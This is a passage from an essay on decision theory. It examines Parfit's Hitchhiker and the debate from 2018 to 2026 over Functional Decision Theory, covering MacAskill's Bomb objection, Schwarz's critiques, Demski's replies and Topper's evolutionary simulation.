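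That is a serious problem if the predictor has studied a copy of him, or if he is playing against one. It is less serious in the desert, where the driver looks at the traveller himself. If he had been the kind of man who pays, she would have seen that he was honest. Here too, solving the hitchhiker's problem seems to require less than FDT provides.

### Whether the driver runs the traveller's algorithm

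MacAskill's other objections concern subjunctive dependence. A predictor can foresee an agent's choice without running or representing the agent's algorithm. She might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or she might know how the agent chose in the past. On the most natural reading of FDT, these are mere correlations, so the theory recommends taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the problem that was meant to motivate it.

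Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, hold that a reliable prediction depends on the agent's algorithm, whatever means the predictor uses. If Death consults a reliable appointment book to find out where a man will be tomorrow, the book lists Damascus because the man's decision procedure returns "stay in Damascus". But they accept that an agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes if the predictor goes only by eye colour. This is consistent with their view, but they still need to explain which predictions depend on the agent's algorithm and which don't. They acknowledge that there is no full theory of when two algorithms are similar enough.

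MacAskill doubts there could be a fact for such a theory to describe. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two machines compute different functions if the sign marks negative numbers abroad, as it does here, but the same function if it marks positive numbers there. MacAskill thinks that nothing in the machines determines which interpretation is right, and likewise that nothing in an agent and someone simulating him determines whether they compute the same function.

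Most of this doesn't seem to apply to the driver. She reads the traveller's face instead of simulating anybody. His face reflects what he believes he will do, and that belief is right if it matches what he does at the cash machine. There is no foreign notation to interpret, since "pay" means the same to him in the desert and at the cash machine.

But it matters how the traveller forms his belief about what he will do. If he works through the decision in advance, then according to FDT his forecast and his later choice are the same computation, and MacAskill can ask what makes them the same. If instead he remembers that he has always paid his debts, his forecast resembles the prediction based on past behaviour, and its connection with his choice may count as a mere correlation under FDT. So the driver avoids the problem of comparing two minds, but a similar problem remains in comparing the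 traveller's forecast with his choice.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) concedes that FDT as stated relies on impossible suppositions and an undefined notion of sameness, and replaces both. It counts two processes as equivalent if some relabelling of inputs and outputs turns one into the other, so the calculators are equivalent whatever the minus sign means. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. He then uses ordinary tests to look for processes in the world that are equivalent to his own decision-making, and departs from CDT only if he can gain by exploiting one. If a predictor bases his prediction on nationality, the agent has no equivalent process to exploit, so he takes both boxes.

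The same post suggests that a human hitchhiker who cannot fake trustworthiness might make himself willing to pay by concentrating on his gratitude to the driver. That would get him home, but he would make this change while still in the desert, and Parfit could have recommended it too.

### Defining the intervention

*Operationalizing FDT*, a forum post, uses the hitchhiker to define what it means to set the output of one's own algorithm. Under CDT, an agent setting his act can cut it off from its causes and then trace its effects. Forgetting everything that depends on the act beforehand makes no difference, because all of that lies in the future and he has not observed it yet. Forgetting does matter in the logical graph, because "I am in town" depends on "Does my algorithm pay?" and the traveller has already observed that he is in town.

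If he cuts the incoming links but keeps that observation, he loses nothing by refusing, so he refuses. If he also forgets every observation that depends on his output, he compares being rescued and paying the fare with not being rescued, and he pays. He would also pay if he forgot those observations without cutting any links, which is a variant of EDT. The two versions that pay give different answers in other cases. Suppose someone has a proof that he will either die soon or burn $10, but not both, although burning the money has no influence on whether he dies. If he keeps the incoming links, he burns the money.

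The post is less definite about how to build the graph. The agent starts with an intuitive guess about which logical facts depend on which, then checks whether his probabilities for them are independent where the graph implies they should be. If he already knows the facts too well for this test, he has to either return to an earlier state of ignorance or judge the facts to be connected when their shortest proofs share structure. By the post's own account, a proper formalization would not need the initial guess.

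The definition also cannot independently support paying. The post includes the forgetting step because, without it, the traveller will not pay unless he has some separate commitment. Someone who thinks the traveller should keep his money can define the intervention without that step.

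## Is paying rational, or only being a payer? The dispute from 2018 to 2026

The formalism alone cannot show that the traveller should pay, so defenders of FDT point out that payers do better. Their critics agree, but deny that this gives the traveller a reason to hand over $1,000 once he is at the cash machine.

### How to measure success

Schwarz argued that whether followers of FDT do better than followers of CDT depends on what one compares. In his main example, a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet about something a man has done that would ruin him if it became public. She is extremely good at predicting how her victims will react, though not infallible. The man is certain that he will never be in this position again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Under FDT he should refuse, because she would probably have left him alone if he were the kind of man who refuses.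 Schwarz calls this advice insane, because the man is already being blackmailed and nothing he does now can change that. In exactly his position, a follower of CDT loses $1, while a follower of FDT is ruined.

The same comparison favours refusing to pay in the city. Of two travellers standing at the cash machine, the one who walks away is $1,000 richer. FDT does better only if one also counts how much more often its followers reach the city. Schwarz agrees that this should count for an engineer building an agent to do well over its whole lifetime. But he thinks it is better to judge a theory by how its followers do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He admits that he cannot prove his test is better.

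Schwarz's test compares only the travellers who reached the city, leaving out the 99% of refusers whom an accurate driver would have abandoned. That looks like survivorship bias. He could answer that the man at the cash machine knows he has already been rescued and wants advice for someone in his position.

FDT does not always win, even by the engineer's measure. If someone punishes agents for following FDT, the engineer should build an agent that follows a different theory. Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated this, and claimed only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on his behaviour in the problem. A problem in which a tyrant burns followers of FDT is unfair, like the one with the sledgehammer-wielding being in Arbital's introduction, but the driver's problem seems fair.

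In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objected that Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they cannot define this class of fair problems. Schwarz had asked what "depends" means in their description of it. If it means evidential dependence, followers of EDT will often do best. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the chooser's winnings depend partly on what is already in the box. A defender of CDT can similarly say that the traveller's fate depended on the driver, whose decision the traveller can no longer affect. The hitchhiker problem is clearly fair only under FDT's own notion of dependence, which CDT's defenders reject.

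Abram Demski offered a definition of fairness in the comments on MacAskill's critique. He would represent each problem as a one-player game, drawn as a tree of chance events and decision points. A strategy specifies what the player does at every decision point. The tree leaves out the theory behind a strategy, so it cannot describe a tyrant who hates FDT. UDT selects the strategy with the highest expected value from the start of the tree. CDT also requires each choice to be best from the point where the player makes it. Demski's definition answers the complaint that nobody has defined fairness, at least for problems that fit such a tree. It does not explain why the traveller should judge his choice from the start of the tree when he is near the end.

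Schwarz also described a problem in which FDT's followers do badly even though nobody is punishing them. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT ruled out having children in this position, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So under FDT he should have children. He and his father both end up worse off than followers of CDT would in their place. One reader replied that the story becomes contradictory if every ancestor followed FDT for the same reason, but Schwarz had meant only that the father probably did.

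This is a serious problem for FDT, but it hardly affects the hitchhiker case. The son makes a sacrifice because of his father's decision, which his own choice only resembles, whereas the traveller's rescue depended on what he himself was going to do.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* cites a 2021 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer with a case in which a follower of CDT, facing a reliable predictor, willingly takes a bet that loses money on average. This counts against CDT even when each decision is judged on its own. But it does little to support paying the driver, since a follower of EDT, who does take such predictions into account, also refuses to pay once he is in the city.

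### Guaranteed payoffs and the bomb

MacAskill's main objection to FDT rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of his situation and of what each option will bring him should take the option with the highest utility, with no need to calculate expected utility. MacAskill thinks that any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle. He answers the complaint that nobody should be completely certain of anything by saying that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

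Several people pointed out in the comments that paying the driver already violates the principle, because the traveller in the city is certain that refusing would leave him $1,000 better off. The principle therefore conflicts with the view that the selfish traveller should pay, and anyone who is sure of one has a reason to reject the other.

In MacAskill's own example, called Bomb, rejecting it leads to a horrible death rather than a $1,000 loss. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free but contains a live bomb that will burn him slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated him to find out which box he would take, and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that he would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted "right", and the agent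 can see the bomb. He is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict him again.

According to MacAskill, FDT implies that he should take the left box and burn. If his algorithm returned "left", the simulation would have returned "left" too, there would almost certainly be no bomb, and he would save $100. To compare the policies, let D be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as dying this way. A policy of taking the left box even after seeing a bomb has an expected cost of D divided by 10²⁴, while a policy of taking the right box costs about $100. The left-box policy is better unless D is more than about $10²⁶. For someone who values his life at $1,000,000, as the traveller does, the left-box policy has an expected cost of a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar.

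Demski accepts the conclusion. He thinks one should judge a policy by the probabilities that generate the problem, and by those probabilities the man who would take the left box nearly always saves $100 and sees no bomb. He compares a man who does see one to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now complains that the bet was foolish. He also thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that one should evaluate the agents from that starting point. Another commenter, who worked at MIRI, compares MacAskill's verdict to calling the passengers on a crashed plane morons for boarding it.

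The same commenter described a bet that a follower of Guaranteed Payoffs could never profit from. A good predictor offers him $2 if he wins a fair coin toss, in return for $1 if he loses, but she will pay only if she predicts that he would pay if he lost. Once he has lost, the principle tells him not to pay. She foresees this, so he never wins anything. Someone who would pay gains 50 cents a toss on average.

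MacAskill objected to judging choices by prior probabilities. Suppose a man expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. By his prior, avocado is the better choice, yet he should obviously choose hummus. Demski replied that this misdescribes the policy, which can be to choose whichever he turns out to like. By the prior, that policy is better than always choosing avocado. An updateless agent therefore differs from other agents only where somebody else has acted on a prediction of how the agent would respond to what it learns, as the driver has.

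Bomb may seem horrifying partly because of its numbers. One commenter observed that most people would not press a button that gave them $100 and carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, although they accept much larger risks every day. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making errors more common. With an error rate of 1%, the left-hand policy would cost $10 on average and the right-hand one about $100. The agent would still be choosing a certain loss of $1,000 over a loss of $100, but the choice would no longer look insane.

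Wei Dai, who devised UDT, was less comfortable with the case than Demski. He pointed out that MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box, so the real agent, who sees a bomb, must be facing one of the predictor's rare mistakes. His response to seeing a bomb did not affect the prediction, so UDT also recommends paying the $100.

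If the simulation also saw a bomb, the agent cannot tell whether he is the simulation or the real man. Suppose he cares only about himself, whichever of the two he is. If he is the simulation, his choice makes no difference to him, because the simulation will end anyway. If he is real, the left box will kill him. So he should take the right box. UDT cannot give this answer, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Dai thought this might be a problem for applying UDT to humans. When another commenter objected that such a man would have wanted to bind himself in advance to take the left box, Dai answered that the man had not done so, and that he was not sure what more to say to him.

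The hitchhiker is selfish too, but the driver does not simulate him, so the life that his policy saves is his own.

There is another difference between the two cases, and it seems to me more important than the size of the loss.

The driver correctly predicted that each traveller who pays her would do so, but the predictor was wrong about anyone who takes the left box after seeing the bomb. That person's policy has brought him nothing except the explosion. One can therefore think that he should take the right box and that the traveller should still pay. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't allow for this distinction, and neither does FDT, which evaluates both choices by the policy behind them. Someone who wants to pay the driver and avoid the bomb still needs a theory that explains why both choices are right.

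*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* explains the bad outcome in Bomb by treating the predictor as another player. A criminal can encrypt a company's files and demand $100, but he is worse off for attacking if the company refuses, so he attacks only companies that he expects to pay. A company that never pays is therefore usually safe. Very rarely, he misjudges such a company, and it loses its files because of a policy that was still worth having. The post counts Parfit's Hitchhiker among the problems with this structure. If that is right, the dispute about the cash machine is an instance of an old question in game theory about whether to honour a commitment that is no longer useful.

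### Judging acts and judging characters

MacAskill proposed a compromise based on a distinction from moral philosophy, between the standard for whether an act is right and the procedure people should use to decide. A utilitarian can hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and still advise people to follow simple rules such as almost never lying. MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which procedure it is best to have, whereas CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, so the theories are not really rivals.

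MacAskill would apply CDT separately to everything, including acts, characters and rules, an approach he calls global CDT. He names Parfit's Hitchhiker as a case it can handle. On this view, the right act in the city is to keep the money, but the right sort of person to be is someone who pays. This is close to Parfit's view, although MacAskill dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that the same thing is both rational and irrational.

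Demski replied that separating the levels clarifies the argument for FDT but doesn't answer it. He thinks the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should consist of the best acts. He also pointed out that global CDT could evaluate "the output of this algorithm on this input". If the driver's prediction depends on that output, the best output for a traveller in the city is "pay". Global CDT then rates not paying as the best act but "pay" as the best output, and the traveller can't follow both verdicts.

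One could take the compromise further and treat FDT as a single, very general precommitment. A follower of CDT would resolve once to act from then on as he would have wanted to bind himself to act. CDT supports this because people who can read him will treat him better afterwards. When he reaches the cash machine, he can agree with MacAskill that paying gains him nothing, and still pay because he has resolved to. He can explain why he is paying without supposing that his algorithm has a different output.

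Whether this would save the traveller depends on his psychology. He must have made the resolution before the driver looks at him, and it must still hold when he is safe and would like to drop it. Parfit's traveller, who was never self-denying, could not have made such a resolution.

Defenders of LDT have a reason to reject even this friendly version. The man in the desert and the man in the city are the same person with the same desires, and a theory of rational choice should help him pursue them. Under the compromise, the man in the desert has to restrain the man in the city as if he were an opponent. A causal theorist can reply that a willingness to pay can get the man rescued when he is in the desert but not once he is in the city, and that it would be odd if this made no difference to what he should do.

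Some critics reject the compromise from the other side because they think decision theory is about which choices are rational, not which dispositions are useful. On this view, the success of payers is a fact about psychology or engineering. This settles the argument only by definition, and knowing which subject his question belongs to doesn't help the traveller decide whether to hand over the money.

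*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* sums up the disagreement as "critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and doubts that the word "rational" can settle who is right. For a man who has already made himself a payer, the disagreement may be mostly verbal, since both sides expect him to pay and are glad for his sake that he is a payer. For a man who reaches the city without having resolved to pay and asks what to do, the disagreement is practical, because MacAskill would tell him to keep the $1,000 and Demski would tell him to pay.

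### Changing what the traveller wants

Schwarz suggested getting the benefits of FDT by changing the agent's desires instead of his decision theory. A blackmail victim who is proud enough would rather be ruined than give in, so under CDT he should refuse to pay, and blackmailers will avoid him. A prisoner who cares about the other's sentence as much as his own has a reason to cooperate. If Schwarz were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would make it follow CDT and care about others. The same method works in Parfit's Hitchhiker. A traveller who would find cheating his rescuer worse than losing $1,000 will pay under CDT, and the driver can see that he will.

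This does not answer the question in Yudkowsky's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, which stipulates a selfish traveller. Schwarz concedes that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT, but he does not think this makes FDT's recommendations correct. His proposal still weakens the practical case for FDT, because it shows that an agent can get the ride without giving up CDT. It also leads to different behaviour in other cases. If a driver rescued him without trying to predict anything, a man who hates cheating people would pay, whereas a selfish follower of FDT would keep his money.

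People often keep their word when it no longer benefits them, and both sides can explain this by natural selection. The forum post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* (2010) compares evolution to the driver. In its version of the story, Omega rescues only those who would afterwards pay it one cent, so everyone who wakes up in safety pays. The post argues that selection has worked on our ancestors in a similar way. Parents who did not look after their children left fewer descendants, and the survivors inherited a tendency to make sacrifices that bring them no further benefit. People feel that they ought to make these sacrifices.

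The post gives two explanations for why a survivor pays Omega. He may care about Omega's interests, or he may be selfish and have a decision theory under which he pays. Both predict the same behaviour, as the post acknowledges, but it favours the second because the first requires the odd assumption that he cares about Omega. The first commenter preferred to say that evolution left our decision theory roughly as economists describe it and changed our desires. It made us bad at lying and made us dislike breaking promises. The hitchhiker then promises sincerely, the driver sees this, and the hitchhiker pays because breaking his promise would feel worse than losing the money.

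The commenter's explanation seems at least as simple, since a dislike of breaking promises would explain much more than paying Omega. The post gives an argument about evolution but no data. If people also pay when nobody could have predicted what they would do, that would support the commenter's explanation.

Topper (2020) tested the idea in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* by simulating the transparent Newcomb problem, which he treats as equivalent to the hitchhiker. The population had 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT. The prizes were 1,000 and 10,000, and the predictor was 99% accurate. After every 100 rounds, 1% of the agents reproduced and 1% died, with the odds favouring higher earners, and a further 0.1% changed type at random. FDT took over within 100 generations. It spread so quickly that even when all the agents started with CDT, the population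 was the same after 200 generations.

This is because a follower of FDT earns an average of 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000, or 9,910 a round, while a follower of CDT earns 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 11,000, or 1,100. Topper then drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, with accuracy always above 50%. FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs, and the lowest accuracy among those three was 68.9%. When the predictor is too unreliable or the prizes are too close in size, a follower of FDT also takes both boxes, and the two types earn the same. At 60% accuracy, for example, leaving the smaller prize earns more on average only if the larger one is more than three times as big.

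Topper hoped that such a simulation would settle the matter better than philosophical argument. But it rewards agents for their average earnings over many rounds, and Schwarz had already granted that FDT can win by this measure, which is the one an engineer would use. The simulation also selects agents for what they do, regardless of their reasons. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a follower of CDT who could not bear to cheat his rescuer would also pay, and would spread just as fast as a follower of FDT, but Topper's population contained no such agents.
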